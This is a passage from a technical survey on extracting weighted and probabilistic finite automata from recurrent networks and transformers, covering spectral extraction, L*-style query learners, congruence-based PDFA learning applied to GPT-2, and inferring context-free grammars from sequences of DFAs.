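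They conclude from the fast decay that the networks compute functions close to those of finite-state machines. They found the same decay in LSTMs, although LSTMs can count. But fast decay doesn't rule out counting. Suppose a model of Dyck-1 opens a bracket with probability ½ at every step and otherwise closes one, or stops if none is open. The string of *i* opening brackets followed by *i* closing ones has probability ½ × ¼ⁱ. In the block with opening brackets as prefixes and closing brackets as suffixes, these values lie on the diagonal and all other entries are 0. The rank is infinite, but the eleventh singular value is below one in a million. A ten-state automaton would fit this block almost perfectly but miss every string nested more than nine deep.

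### Negative values and wrong totals

The procedure does not guarantee that the outputs are probabilities. In Ayache and colleagues' experiments, the WFAs with the best perplexity gave negative values to between 0% and 41% of the test strings. They replaced each negative value with 10⁻³⁰ before computing the perplexity, because a negative number has no real logarithm.

They argue that these strings must be very unlikely under the network, and the arithmetic supports this. The logarithm of 10⁻³⁰ to base 2 is about −100, so negative strings with a combined probability of just 1% would roughly double the perplexity. Unlikely strings are affected most because the truncated decomposition only keeps the absolute error small. An error of 10⁻⁶ hardly changes a probability of 0.1 but can easily make a probability of 10⁻⁹ negative. This matters for safety questions because forbidden strings are often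 improbable.

The values may also fail to sum to 1. If A is the sum of the symbol matrices, the total over all strings is αᵀ(I + A + A² + …)β. When every eigenvalue of A is smaller than 1 in absolute value, this total equals αᵀ(I − A)⁻¹β, and dividing α by it makes the values sum to 1, though the negative values remain.

In *Localising Stochasticity in Weighted Automata*, Agarwal and Thakkar (2026) give a stronger repair for WFAs whose weights are all non-negative and whose total weight over all strings is finite. They rescale the machine so that the weights leaving each state and the weight for stopping there sum to 1. To do this, they compute the total weight of all completions from each state, then multiply each transition weight by the total for the state it enters and divide it by the total for the state it leaves. These totals cancel along a path, so string values change only by a constant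 factor.

If weights can be negative, the condition on single states does not guarantee a probability distribution. Agarwal and Thakkar give a one-state machine with initial weight 1, a loop on *a* of weight 2 and a stopping weight of −1. The loop and stopping weights sum to 1, but *a* has value −2, *aa* has value −4, and the sum over all strings diverges. A singular value decomposition usually produces both positive and negative weights, so the rescaling rarely applies to its output.

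Another option is to rule out negative weights from the start. Suresh, Roark and colleagues (2021), in *Approximating probabilistic models as weighted finite automata*, fix a deterministic automaton and choose its probabilities to minimise the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the source model. In the basic case, a symbol's probability in a given state is the expected number of times the source produces that symbol while the automaton is in that state, divided by the total expected count for the state. The output is always a distribution, but the user has to supply the states. The next section covers learning a PDFA by queries, which finds the states as well.

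### Weighted automata as linear recurrent networks

A WFA is a second-order recurrent network without activation functions, as Rabusseau, Li and Precup (2019) prove in *Connecting Weighted Automata and Recurrent Neural Networks through Spectral Learning*. An ordinary RNN adds a contribution from the input to one from the hidden state. In a second-order network, each component of the new state is instead a weighted sum of products of one input component and one state component.

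If each symbol enters the network as a one-hot vector, with a 1 in its own position and 0 elsewhere, the products of input and hidden units select one matrix per symbol. Without an activation function, the update is then exactly that of a WFA, so a linear second-order network with *n* hidden units computes the same functions as a WFA with *n* states. When spectral extraction fails on a second-order network with one-hot inputs despite a good basis, the activation function is the cause.

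The network form can also take mixtures of symbols as input. In the counting example, the input (½, ½) represents half an *a* and half a *b*. The network then applies the average of A_a and A_b, which is the identity matrix, so the count stays the same. Rabusseau and colleagues use this property to extend spectral learning to sequences of continuous vectors.

Li, Precup and Rabusseau (2020), in *Connecting Weighted Automata, Tensor Networks and Recurrent Neural Networks through Spectral Learning*, address the size of the Hankel matrix. A WFA's values on all strings of length *l* form an array with *l* indices, in which each entry is a product of small matrices. This format is called a tensor train. For four symbols and length 20, the array has about 1.1 trillion entries, but a ten-state WFA describes them all with 400 transition weights because it reuses the same four matrices at every position.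 Li and colleagues run the spectral algorithm directly on tensor trains, which takes exponentially less time than using the full matrices, provided that the Hankel matrices are already in this format.

### The best automaton of a given size

Truncating the singular value decomposition gives the best matrix of rank *r*, but not necessarily the best WFA with *r* states. Consider a language model that produces ε and *aa* with probability ½ each. With ε, *a* and *aa* as prefixes and suffixes, its Hankel matrix is

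H = [[½, 0, ½], [0, ½, 0], [½, 0, 0]],

with singular values 0.81, 0.5 and 0.31. The string *aa* fills three cells, each containing ½. If only the largest singular value is kept, these cells become 0.36, 0 and 0.36. The truncated matrix gives *aa* two different values, so it isn't the Hankel matrix of any function.

For alphabets of one letter, a theorem by Adamyan, Arov and Krein (1971) shows that the best Hankel matrix of rank *k* is as close to the original as the best rank-*k* matrix of any kind, if the error is the spectral norm (the largest singular value of the difference between the two matrices). This error is the (*k* + 1)-th singular value of the original matrix. In the example, the best one-state WFA gives ½ to ε and 0 to every other string, with an error of 0.5. The spectral procedure gives 0.585 to ε, with an error of 0.54.

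*Optimal Spectral-Norm Approximate Minimization of Weighted Finite Automata* (Balle, Lacroce and colleagues, 2021) turned the theorem into an algorithm that shrinks a one-letter WFA to a chosen size. *Optimal Approximate Minimization of One-Letter Weighted Finite Automata* (Lacroce, Balle and colleagues, 2023) gives a closed-form solution that can be computed in polynomial time. *Extracting Weighted Automata for Approximate Minimization in Language Modelling* (Lacroce, Panangaden and Rabusseau, 2021) applies the approach to any one-letter language model, including a transformer, even if its Hankel matrix has infinite rank. The method queries the model on strings up to length *n* and treats longer strings as having probability 0. The error is at most the optimum plus twice the total probability of the longer strings. If that probability is 0.5%, the error exceeds the optimum by at most 0.01.

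The spectral norm is useful for verification because no string's value can differ by more than the error. It doesn't preserve totals, however. The following two-state machines all approximate the model that produces ε and *aa*, and all give 0 to strings of odd length:

| Machine | ε | *aa* | *aaaa* | Total over all strings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0 | 1 |
| Spectral procedure | 0.585 | 0.262 | 0.117 | 1.06 |
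| Optimum in spectral norm | 0.500 | 0.309 | 0.191 | 1.31 |
| Probabilities fitted to two alternating states, as in Suresh and colleagues | 0.667 | 0.222 | 0.074 | 1 |

The machine that is optimal in the spectral norm has the worst total, so an analyst who needs probabilities should either fit them directly or rescale the result.

With two or more letters, the order of the symbols matters, and the complex analysis behind the one-letter theorem no longer applies directly. In *Towards an AAK Theory Approach to Approximate Minimization in the Multi-Letter Case*, Lacroce, Panangaden and Rabusseau (2022) restate the problem in a theory of non-commuting variables, where a theorem guarantees that a best approximation exists. They leave open how to construct it. For realistic alphabets, truncation remains the practical method, though its result is not guaranteed to be optimal.

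### Transformers

The spectral procedure uses only a model's outputs, so it applies to transformers without changes. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (Agarwal, Faizi and colleagues, 2026) also gives a structural argument for a one-layer transformer. Attention computes a weighted average of vectors, one for each symbol read so far. A recurrent network can maintain this average by storing the total weight and the current average and updating both at each symbol. The printed construction divides by the total weight once too often, but removing the last division corrects it. The weights also depend on the last symbol, so a network that reads from left to right needs a pair of stored values for each symbol that might come last.

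Agarwal and colleagues then apply the spectral procedure, using every string of up to θ symbols as both a prefix and a suffix. With two symbols and θ = 10, the matrix has 2,047 rows. It would have 2.5 billion for a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, even at θ = 2, so extraction from a real language model requires a sampled basis.

The resulting WFA is usually only an approximation, even for very simple attention. A single attention head that weights all positions equally can compute the fraction of *a*'s in a string. For the prefix *aⁱ* and the suffix *bʲ*, this fraction is *i*/(*i* + *j*). The matrix of these values for *i* and *j* from 1 to *m* is invertible for every *m*, so the Hankel matrix has infinite rank and no WFA computes the fraction exactly. But the singular values fall very quickly, so a small WFA can closely approximate the fraction on short strings.

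Work on large language models has found a clearer linear structure in the logits, the scores that softmax converts into probabilities. *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models* (2025) examines matrices of logits whose rows are histories and whose columns are possible continuations, and finds that low-rank matrices approximate them well. The *i*-th singular value falls roughly as a power of *i*, with nearly the same exponent in smaller submatrices. The singular values don't drop sharply at any point, so there is no obvious number of states to choose for an automaton. If the exponent were 1, for example, halving the spectral error would require doubling the rank.

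The exponential in softmax can destroy low-rank structure. The matrix [[0, 0], [0, 1]] has rank 1, but exponentiating each entry gives [[1, 1], [1, 2.72]], which has rank 2. This is one reason to factor the logits instead of the probabilities. According to *Provably Learning from Modern Language Models via Low Logit Rank* (2025), a language model whose logit matrix has low rank is essentially equivalent to an input-switched affine network, in which each symbol selects a matrix and an offset that update the hidden state.

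This update differs from a WFA's only by an offset, which can be included by adding a state component fixed at 1, like the first component of (1, *d*) in the depth counter. The only other difference is that the output passes through softmax. Two of these networks predict the same distributions if and only if their logits, after subtracting the mean, agree after every history, so the polynomial-time equivalence test for WFAs also works for these networks.

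## Learning weighted automata by queries

The spectral procedure works from prefixes and suffixes that the analyst chooses in advance, and a bad choice can reveal nothing about the function. Query-based learners add prefixes and suffixes during the run, using counterexamples to find what the table lacks. Some of these learners produce WFAs and others PDFAs, which matters for verification because threshold questions are undecidable for WFAs in general but easy for PDFAs.

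### L* with linear combinations

In the weighted form of L* that Balle and Mohri describe, a table is closed if the row of every extended string is a linear combination of the access strings' rows, rather than an exact copy of one of them. The coefficients become transition weights, so a symbol can lead to a mixture of states.

Suppose the target is f(w) = 1 + the number of *a*'s in *w*, over the symbols *a* and *b*. At first ε is the only access string and the only suffix, and its entry is 1. The entries for *a* and *b* are 2 and 1, which are both multiples of 1, so the table is closed. The proposed WFA has one state, which doubles its value at each *a* and leaves it unchanged at each *b*. This is correct for ε and *a* but gives 4 instead of 3 for *aa*. The teacher returns *aa*, and the learner adds the suffix *a*:

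| Prefix | ε | *a* |
|---|---|---|
| ε (access) | 1 | 2 |
| *a* | 2 | 3 |
| *b* | 1 | 2 |

The row (2, 3) is not a multiple of (1, 2), so *a* becomes an access string. Its extension *aa* has the row (3, 4), which equals 2 × (2, 3) − (1, 2). The rows of *b* and *ab* repeat those of ε and *a*, so the table is closed again, and the resulting two-state WFA is exact. Ordinary L* would never finish on this function, because *a*, *aa*, *aaa* and so on all have different rows.

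With exact answers, every counterexample raises the rank of the table by at least one. By the rank theorem, the rank can't exceed *n*, the number of states in the smallest WFA for the target, so the learner needs at most *n* counterexamples.

A network's answers contain small errors, so a row almost never exactly equals a linear combination of other rows. *Weighted Automata Extraction from Recurrent Neural Networks via Regression on State Spaces* (Okudono, Waga and colleagues, 2020) therefore treats singular values below a threshold, the rank tolerance, as zero. If the tolerance is too large, the learner may ignore a counterexample. If it is too small, the WFA fits the errors and can be very wrong on long strings. The learner starts with a large tolerance and multiplies it by a fixed factor below 1 whenever the search returns the same counterexample twice in a row, which shows that the WFA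 did not change enough the first time.

### Guiding the search with the network's hidden state

Okudono and colleagues' main contribution is a new way to search for counterexamples. Trying all strings in order of length wastes many queries on strings that lead the network to nearly the same hidden state. To avoid this, they fit a regression that predicts the WFA's vector after a string from the network's hidden state after the same string. Their experiments use Gaussian process regression, which interpolates between known points, but other regression methods would also work.

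The search keeps a queue of candidate strings, initially containing only ε. It takes the candidate with the highest priority and compares the outputs of the network and the WFA. If they differ by at least 0.05, the string is a counterexample. If not, the search refits the regression if its predictions have become inconsistent, maps the hidden state to a WFA vector and counts how many earlier strings landed near that vector. If the count exceeds *M*, the search treats the region as explored and does not extend the string. Otherwise it adds every one-symbol extension to the queue. Each extension's priority is the distance from the string's vector to the nearest earlier vector, so the search moves into unexplored regions first.

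"Near" has a precise definition here. For a WFA with *n* states and final weights βᵢ, two vectors *x* and *y* are near each other if

Σ βᵢ²(xᵢ − yᵢ)² < e²/n,

where *e* is the permitted error of 0.05. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the outputs for two such vectors differ by less than *e*. The definition ignores differences in components that have no direct effect on the output.

The search might never end, so the program also accepts the WFA once the most promising candidate is longer than 20 symbols, the maximum length in the training data. This rule saves time but does not give the kind of probabilistic guarantee that random testing does.

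The experiments used two-layer LSTMs trained to imitate random WFAs with 10 to 20 states, 4 to 15 symbols and outputs between 0 and 1. When the training strings covered the input space uniformly, the guided search gained very little over breadth-first search. With *M* = 5, it extracted WFAs in 6,394 seconds on average, with a mean squared error of 0.00044 against the networks (a typical error of about 0.02). A breadth-first search through 5,000 further strings per query reached 0.00042 in 6,549 seconds.

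The guided search did better when all copies of a letter in a training string had to be adjacent, so that *aabccc* could occur but *aaba* could not. In this setting, the search with *M* = 2 had the lowest average error of all the methods tested. Okudono and colleagues suggest that the networks behave unpredictably on strings unlike their training data, and that counterexamples of this kind don't help the WFA. The method is slow. In the uniform setting with 15 symbols, the guided runs averaged between 7,300 and 10,000 seconds, with a time limit of 10,000.

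The WFAs ran much faster than the networks, taking an average of 0.023 milliseconds per string instead of 30, which is about 1,300 times as fast. Only part of this speedup comes from the automaton itself, because the network ran on a GPU and the WFA on a CPU. An LSTM of this size needs around 40,000 multiplications per symbol, while a WFA with 38 states, the average for the largest targets, needs about 1,400. This difference accounts for a factor of about 30, and most of the rest is probably software overhead.

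Okudono and colleagues also tested a function that no WFA can compute, for the same reason that none recognises Dyck-1. Its input strings contain round brackets and digits. A string with unbalanced brackets has value 0, and a balanced one has value 1 − (½)ᴺ, where *N* is its greatest nesting depth. For example, `((3)(7))` has value ¾.

The method extracted a three-state WFA with *M* = 5 and a six-state WFA with *M* = 15 from an LSTM trained on this function. The first handled brackets to depth 1 and the second to depth 2. In the smaller WFA, the matrices for all ten digits differ from the identity matrix by less than 0.003 in every entry, which is correct because digits do not affect the value. As with DFAs, a longer search produced an automaton that handled deeper nesting but did not capture the general rule.

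### Learning a PDFA with a tolerance

A WFA learned by queries can still output negative numbers where the network outputs probabilities. *Learning Deterministic Weighted Automata with Queries and Counterexamples* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2019) avoids this by learning a PDFA. Its learner moves between single states, as L* does, but uses a different kind of table entry and a looser test for equal rows.

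The entry for prefix *p* and suffix *s* is the network's probability for the last symbol of *s*, given *p* and the earlier symbols of *s*. For example, the entry in column *ba* is the probability that *a* follows *pb*. The first columns are the single symbols and the end marker, so every row begins with a complete next-symbol distribution. The table doesn't use whole-string probabilities because they become so small on long strings that all long prefixes would look alike.

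Because exact matches are rare, the learner treats two rows as equal if no entry differs by more than a tolerance *t*, which was 0.1 in most experiments.

Equality within a tolerance is not transitive. Suppose the tolerance *t* is 0.1 and the probability that the next symbol is *a* is 0.10 after one prefix, 0.18 after a second and 0.26 after a third. The first two probabilities differ by 0.08, as do the last two, but the first and third differ by 0.16. The second prefix can therefore share a state with either of the others, but all three can't share one. The probabilities don't determine which pair to merge, and the choice can affect the rest of the automaton.

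The learner settles such cases by clustering the prefixes in four steps:

1. Group the prefixes that a chain of nearly equal rows connects.
2. Split any cluster from which the same symbol leads to different clusters.
3. Split any cluster that contains two rows more than *t* apart.
4. Repeat step 2, because the splits in step 3 may have created new conflicts.

After the first step, the learner only splits clusters, so it must finish, at the latest when each cluster holds one prefix. Each cluster then becomes a state. The state's distribution is the average of its prefixes' distributions, weighted by the probability that the network produces each prefix.

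Weiss and colleagues give an example with *t* = 0.1. The final table is below, with the rows sorted by the state that the four steps assign to each prefix:

| Prefix | *a* | *b* | end | *aa* | *ba* | State |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ε | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 1 |
| *a* | 0.7 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2 |
| *bb* | 0.7 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2 |
| *aa* | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 3 |
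| *aaa* | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 3 |
| *b* | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 4 |

Step 1 puts ε, *aa*, *aaa* and *b* in one cluster, and *a* and *bb* in another. Reading *a* after ε leads to the second cluster, but reading *a* after *aa* leads to the first, so step 2 gives ε its own cluster. In the column *ba*, the value for *aaa* is within 0.1 of the values for *aa* and *b*, but those two values are 0.2 apart. Step 3 therefore separates *b* from *aa* and *aaa*. The resulting PDFA has four states. Its next-symbol probabilities are within 0.1 of the target's after every string, though it isn't identical to the target.

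### Stopping early, and what the learner guarantees

A large target can take too long to learn completely, so the analyst can limit the running time or the size of the table. When the learner reaches the limit, it builds a PDFA from the unfinished table and assigns each missing transition to the cluster that fits best. It examines the most probable prefixes first, so an unfinished table at least covers the common strings.

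The learner can also skip a prefix if its last symbol has a probability below a cut-off, which was 0.01 in most runs. It applies a similar cut-off to suffixes. Networks rarely learn a probability of exactly 0, and training has not shaped their behaviour after a symbol that should never occur, so exploring what follows such a symbol can add many useless states. The cut-offs are risky for safety questions, because a forbidden string may well contain a low-probability symbol, and the PDFA's behaviour after it is then only a guess. An analyst who cares about these strings should set the cut-offs to 0 and accept a larger table.

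Weiss and colleagues prove that when the target is a language model, the learner always returns a valid PDFA, even if it stops early. After every prefix in the table, the PDFA's next-symbol probabilities are within *t* of the network's, and the learner keeps adding prefixes as it runs. For prefixes outside the table, the evidence of agreement comes from random tests with at most 500 samples per equivalence query, and the usual sampling bound applies.

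The tolerance applies to single symbols, and errors can multiply along a string. If the PDFA gives a symbol probability 0.6 where the network gives 0.5, and this happens 20 times in a row, the PDFA gives the string about 38 times the probability that the network does. Thresholding the probability of whole strings therefore requires a much smaller *t* than comparing next-symbol predictions.

### Comparison with spectral extraction and n-grams

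Weiss and colleagues compared their learner with spectral extraction, *n*-grams and ALERGIA, an older method that learns a PDFA from samples alone. Methods like ALERGIA arrange the samples in a prefix tree and repeatedly merge its states (*Learning specifications for reactive synthesis with safety constraints*, 2026). That paper builds a safety specification into the merging so that the learned PDFA satisfies it.

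The targets were LSTMs trained on ten SPiCe problems and on three small automata with unbounded history, abbreviated UHL. The table gives the word error rate, which is the share of positions at which the extracted model and the network disagree on the most likely next symbol:

| Network | Symbols | PDFA | Spectral WFA | *n*-gram | ALERGIA | States in the PDFA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPiCe 0 | 4 | 0.084 | 0.053 | 0.096 | 0.353 | 4,988 |
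| SPiCe 1 | 20 | 0.093 | 0.319 | 0.337 | 0.376 | 152 |
| SPiCe 2 | 10 | 0.080 | 0.263 | 0.278 | 0.419 | 962 |
| SPiCe 3 | 10 | 0.327 | 0.466 | 0.460 | 0.679 | 675 |
| SPiCe 4 | 33 | 0.301 | 0.453 | 0.099 | 0.639 | 4,999 |
| SPiCe 6 | 60 | 0.593 | 0.705 | 0.285 | 0.687 | 5,000 |
| SPiCe 7 | 20 | 0.626 | 0.801 | 0.441 | 0.735 | 4,996 |
| SPiCe 9 | 11 | 0.503 | 0.303 | 0.123 | 0.501 | 4,992 |
| SPiCe 10 | 20 | 0.651 | 0.845 | 0.348 | 0.810 | 4,987 |
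| SPiCe 14 | 27 | 0.442 | 0.531 | 0.079 | 0.641 | 4,999 |
| UHL 1 | 2 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.129 | 0.004 | 9 |
| UHL 2 | 5 | 0.000 | 0.002 | 0.120 | 0.023 | 5 |
| UHL 3 | 2 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.189 | 0.020 | 4 |

The PDFA was clearly the best model on SPiCe 1 to 3, which are small synthetic problems, even though the spectral and *n*-gram columns show the best score from a range of model sizes. The result depended on the tolerance *t*. On SPiCe 1 with *t* = 0.1, the learner accepted a PDFA with one state and an error rate of 0.376. Lowering *t* to 0.05 gave 152 states and an error rate of 0.093. Weiss and colleagues recommend starting with a large tolerance and reducing it if the learner reaches equivalence suspiciously quickly.

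On the last six SPiCe problems in the table, the *n*-gram did best by a wide margin. In SPiCe's real-world data, the next symbol depends mostly on the few before it, and an *n*-gram only has to count what follows each short context. With 33 symbols, about 40 million contexts of up to five symbols are possible, but the best *n*-gram for SPiCe 4 contains only 186,601 of them. The five million samples used to build it could cover the common contexts well.

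The PDFA learner had a limit of 5,000 prefixes. On these six problems and on SPiCe 0, the PDFA ended with almost that many states, so the limit stopped the learner while it was still finding new states. A prefix also records the whole string from its beginning, and with 33 symbols there are 1,089 strings of length 2. The learner therefore fills its table with prefixes that cover only the first few symbols, whereas an *n*-gram applies the same short contexts at every position.

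The *n*-gram predicts poorly when it needs information from before its context window. UHL 1 moves around a cycle of nine states, whatever symbols it reads. The more likely symbol is 0 in six of the states and 1 in the other three. A model must know the current position in the cycle to predict correctly, but the last five symbols give only partial information about it. The best *n*-gram was wrong 12.9% of the time. The problem is more severe for UHL 3, which tracks whether the numbers of 0s and 1s so far are even or odd, because a single symbol outside the window can reverse the parity.

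The PDFA learner recovered the exact structure of all three UHL automata. For UHL 1, it found the nine states in 15 seconds. The spectral method also predicted every symbol correctly, but its best WFA had rank 80 and took 56 seconds. Every PDFA is also a WFA, so nine states would suffice, and the additional states probably encode small errors in the network. The PDFA learner also recovered the right structure from networks trained on seven weighted versions of the Tomita grammars, a standard set of small regular languages. Each took about a minute.

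For word-level text, where the alphabet has thousands of symbols, another approach avoids L*. Wei, Zhang and Sun (2022), in *Extracting Weighted Finite Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks for Natural Languages*, run a classifier on a dataset, cluster its outputs after each word and count how often each word moves the output from one cluster to another. The counts give one matrix per word, but rare words leave most rows empty. In a set of news titles with 20,317 distinct words, the median word occurs only about twice. Wei and colleagues fill an empty row with the behaviour of similar clusters, combined with some probability of staying in the same cluster. Filling the empty rows with uniform probabilities gave a WFA that agreed with the classifier on 60% of test titles, and the new rule raised this to 80%. With two further improvements, agreement reached 84% on the titles and 94% on a set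 of toxic and harmless comments. These figures measure agreement only on the final label, and the method gives no guarantee for other strings.

### Replacing the tolerance with an equivalence

In 2023, Mayr, Yovine and colleagues published a PDFA learner that removes the arbitrary choice between clusterings by comparing distributions with an equivalence relation. Because the relation is transitive, only one grouping is possible. The simplest such relation divides the range from 0 to 1 into κ equal intervals and treats two distributions as equivalent if, for each symbol, their probabilities fall in the same interval. With κ = 10, the probabilities 0.10 and 0.18 fall in the same interval, and 0.26 falls in the next.

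In *Congruence-based Learning of Probabilistic Deterministic Finite Automata*, Carrasco, Mayr and Yovine (2024) develop the theory behind this approach. Two strings are equivalent if the model's next-symbol distributions remain equivalent after every possible continuation. Appending the same symbol to two equivalent strings gives equivalent strings, so the relation is a congruence and its classes can serve as states. If there are finitely many classes and the equivalence queries are exact, L* with this notion of equality terminates and returns a PDFA with the fewest possible states. There are finitely many classes exactly when some PDFA matches the model up to the chosen equivalence. This extends the classical theorem for regular languages, on which L* rests, to language models.

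The analyst can choose when to treat two next-symbol distributions as equivalent, depending on the question. One option requires them to have the same *r* most likely symbols, and another also requires those symbols to be in the same order. A PDFA that matches the network under the first option with *r* = 1 has a word error rate of 0. A third option requires only that the same symbols have non-zero probability. Intervals remain useful for numerical accuracy, because a PDFA learned with κ intervals has next-symbol probabilities within 1/κ of the network's.

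Fixed intervals can create unnecessary states because they separate similar probabilities that lie on either side of a boundary. With κ = 10, for example, 0.19 and 0.21 fall in different intervals although they differ by only 0.02. Weiss and colleagues considered intervals in 2019 but thought them too strict for this reason. Carrasco and colleagues give an example with three distributions and a tolerance of 0.15, in which one of the three valid groupings produces two states and the others produce three. Intervals narrow enough to guarantee the same accuracy also produce three states.

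The tolerance approach has a deeper problem, which they show with a model over the single symbol *a*. After *aⁿ*, the probability of another *a* is 0.4 if *n* is on a list with ever-growing gaps, such as 1, 2, 4, 7, 11 and so on, and 0.6 otherwise. A one-state PDFA that always gives 0.5 is within 0.15 of this model everywhere. But any two strings with different lengths on the list eventually behave differently. For example, adding one *a* to *a* gives a length on the list, while adding one *a* to *aa* does not, so the next probabilities differ by 0.2. A learner that merges strings only if their futures stay within 0.15 of each other therefore needs infinitely many states and never finds the one-state answer.

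Intervals solve this case only if 0.4 and 0.6 fall in the same one. With κ = 3, both lie between ⅓ and ⅔, and the congruence-based learner returns a single state. But κ must be at least 7 to guarantee an error of at most 0.15, and with κ = 7 the two probabilities fall in different intervals, so this learner also fails to terminate. Its goal is clearly defined, unlike that of the tolerance-based learner, but the analyst may have to try several values of κ to find one that gives a small automaton.

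### Learning from constrained large language models

A large language model's vocabulary has too many tokens for an ordinary observation table. One way to make the problem manageable is to study the model only on strings of a certain form. A guide automaton specifies which symbols may come next, and the learner learns the guided model. A sampling rule may narrow the allowed symbols further, for example to the two most likely.

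Constraints of this kind set many probabilities to 0, which can affect more than the excluded strings. Suppose that after an initial *b*, a model can generate *a*, generate *b* or stop, and stopping is always the least likely option. If the sampling rule keeps only the two most likely options, a string that begins with *b* never ends. If *b* is the first symbol with probability 0.7, the finite strings have a total probability of 0.3. An analyst who calculates the risk of forbidden strings must therefore check whether generation can continue forever.

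*Analyzing constrained LLM through PDFA-learning* (Carrasco, Mayr and colleagues, 2024) adapts the congruence to this setting. Two possible strings belong to the same class if they have equivalent distributions after every continuation that is possible for both, and all impossible strings form one further class. The paper's learner, Omit-Zero, doesn't query impossible strings. On random PDFAs with 1,000 states and mostly zero probabilities, it was about 24 times as fast as the 2023 learner, and about three times as fast when the 2023 learner's teacher filtered out impossible strings.

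They applied Omit-Zero to OpenAI's 2019 language model GPT-2. In the first study, the guide allowed "The man was trained in" or "The woman was trained in", followed by one of ten fields such as medicine or art. The sampling rule kept the two most likely fields. The results depended heavily on how the tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens, treated the space before a word. With the space, "medicine" is a single token. Without it, the word becomes "med", "ic" and "ine", and its probability is the product of three token probabilities.

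| Tokenizer setting | After "The man was trained in" | After "The woman was trained in" |
|---|---|---|
| With the space | medicine 0.57, engineering 0.43 | medicine 0.65, business 0.35 |
| Without the space | art 0.72, math 0.28 | art 0.80, engineering 0.20 |

Changing this tokenizer setting altered the most likely field for both sentences, whereas changing "man" to "woman" altered it only for the second. Anyone using an extracted PDFA to measure bias should therefore repeat the extraction with more than one tokenizer setting.

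The second study tested whether samples from the PDFA resemble samples from GPT-2. The guide restricted GPT-2 to decimal numbers between 0 and 1, generated one digit at a time. The learner had 30 seconds. With 10,000 samples, none of the statistical tests found a difference between the two distributions (p-values ranged from 0.49 to 0.99).

The match was weaker when the guide allowed all 994 of GPT-2's numeric tokens. With the numbers sorted into 10 bins, the PDFA still matched GPT-2, while Outlines, a tool for constrained generation, clearly differed from it. With 20 bins, the PDFA also differed from GPT-2 in the tests. Learning the PDFA and drawing the samples took 308 seconds, compared with 400 for Outlines. A PDFA can closely reproduce a language model on a narrow task with a small alphabet, but these results don't show that it would do so on open-ended text.

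All of these PDFA learners need next-symbol probabilities, which some systems don't reveal. *PDFA Distillation via String Probability Queries* (2024) presents a learner that needs only the probabilities of whole strings. Dividing the probability of *wa* by that of *w* doesn't directly give the probability of *a* after *w*, because the result is also multiplied by the stopping probability after *wa* and divided by the stopping probability after *w*. The learner therefore has to infer the next-symbol probabilities as it builds the automaton. In experiments on trained networks, it produced automata with low errors and relatively few states.

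## Inferring a context-free grammar from a sequence of finite automata

WFAs and PDFAs have no stack, so they don't capture the rule behind brackets nested to any depth. Yellin and Weiss look for that rule in the series of DFAs that L* proposes before it stops. If each DFA adds the same piece to the one before, that piece is the recursive step of a grammar. Their method recovers this step and writes it as a context-free grammar, and it works on RNNs that have no built-in stack.

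### Patterns and the rules that attach them

The method builds DFAs from smaller pieces called patterns. A pattern is a DFA with one exit state instead of a set of accepting states. No path may return to the initial state or continue from the exit state, unless they are the same state, in which case the pattern is circular. The middle of a pattern may contain loops. The DFA rejects wherever a transition is missing.

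Two non-circular patterns can combine in two ways. Serial composition merges the exit state of the first with the initial state of the second, so *a* and *b* combine into *ab*. Circular composition also merges the exit state of the second with the initial state of the first, so `(` and `)` combine into a loop that accepts the empty string, `()`, `()()` and so on. In both cases, the join state is the state where the first pattern ends and the second begins.

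A pattern rule set (PRS) generates a sequence of DFAs by starting with one pattern and attaching others. It has three types of rule:

- A starting rule supplies the first pattern. If the pattern is circular, the rule can also attach it to the initial state of a later DFA.
- A circular rule attaches a circular pattern at the join state of a composite pattern. A string may then go round the new loop any number of times between the two halves.
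- A serial rule attaches a non-circular pattern at the join state, so that it may occur once between the two halves.

The serial rule copies the transitions that lead from the join state into the second half and makes the copies, called connecting transitions, start at the new pattern's exit. If the rule merged that exit with the join state instead, the new pattern could repeat, and a DFA for *aⁿbⁿ* would accept *aababb*. Any attachment must also leave the DFA deterministic, so the join state can't already have a transition on a symbol that begins the new pattern.

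For Dyck-1, a starting rule supplies the loop made from `(` and `)`, and a circular rule attaches another copy of that loop at the loop's join state. Each use of the circular rule adds one state and one level of nesting, which matches the growth pattern described earlier.

### Recovering the grammar of *aⁿbⁿ*

Suppose L* proposes the three DFAs below, each of which contains the one before. State 0 is initial and state 2 is accepting throughout.

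| DFA | New pattern | Connecting transition | Longest accepted string |
|---|---|---|---|
| A₁ | 0 –*a*→ 1 –*b*→ 2 | none | *ab* |
| A₂ | 1 –*a*→ 3 –*b*→ 4 | 4 –*b*→ 2 | *aabb* |
| A₃ | 3 –*a*→ 5 –*b*→ 6 | 6 –*b*→ 4 | *aaabbb* |

The algorithm takes A₁ as the starting pattern, *ab*. It then runs A₁ and A₂ side by side and pairs the states that the same strings reach. States 0, 1 and 2 of A₂ are paired with states of A₁, so states 3 and 4 are new. The new pattern must begin at state 1, the only old state that new transitions leave. No new transition enters state 1, so the pattern isn't circular. Its exit is state 4, the new state with a transition back into the old part. The path from 1 to 4 reads *ab*, so the new pattern is a copy of the first.

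State 1 lies in the middle of the original *ab*, so it must be the join state that divides *ab* into *a* and *b*. The algorithm therefore records a serial rule, which allows a new *ab* between the *a* and the *b* of an existing one. From A₂ to A₃, the new *ab* starts at state 3, the join state of the copy inserted in the previous step. This change follows the same rule, and the rule set is complete.

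Converting the rules to a grammar is mechanical. If Z is the variable for *ab*, the pattern itself gives Z → *ab* and the serial rule gives Z → *a*Z*b*:

Z → *ab* | *a*Z*b*

Each of the three DFAs accepts at most three strings, but the grammar generates *aⁿbⁿ* for every *n* from 1 upwards.

A circular rule needs one more variable, because the inserted pattern may repeat. If it inserts pattern R between P₁ and P₂, the conversion gives P → P₁ C P₂ and C → CC | R. Yellin and Weiss prove that the converted grammar generates exactly the language of the rule set, but it can be larger than necessary. Dyck-2 needs only four productions, which replace D with the empty string, (D), [D] or DD. The conversion produces twelve:

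- S → C
- C → CC | P | Q
- P → (C′)
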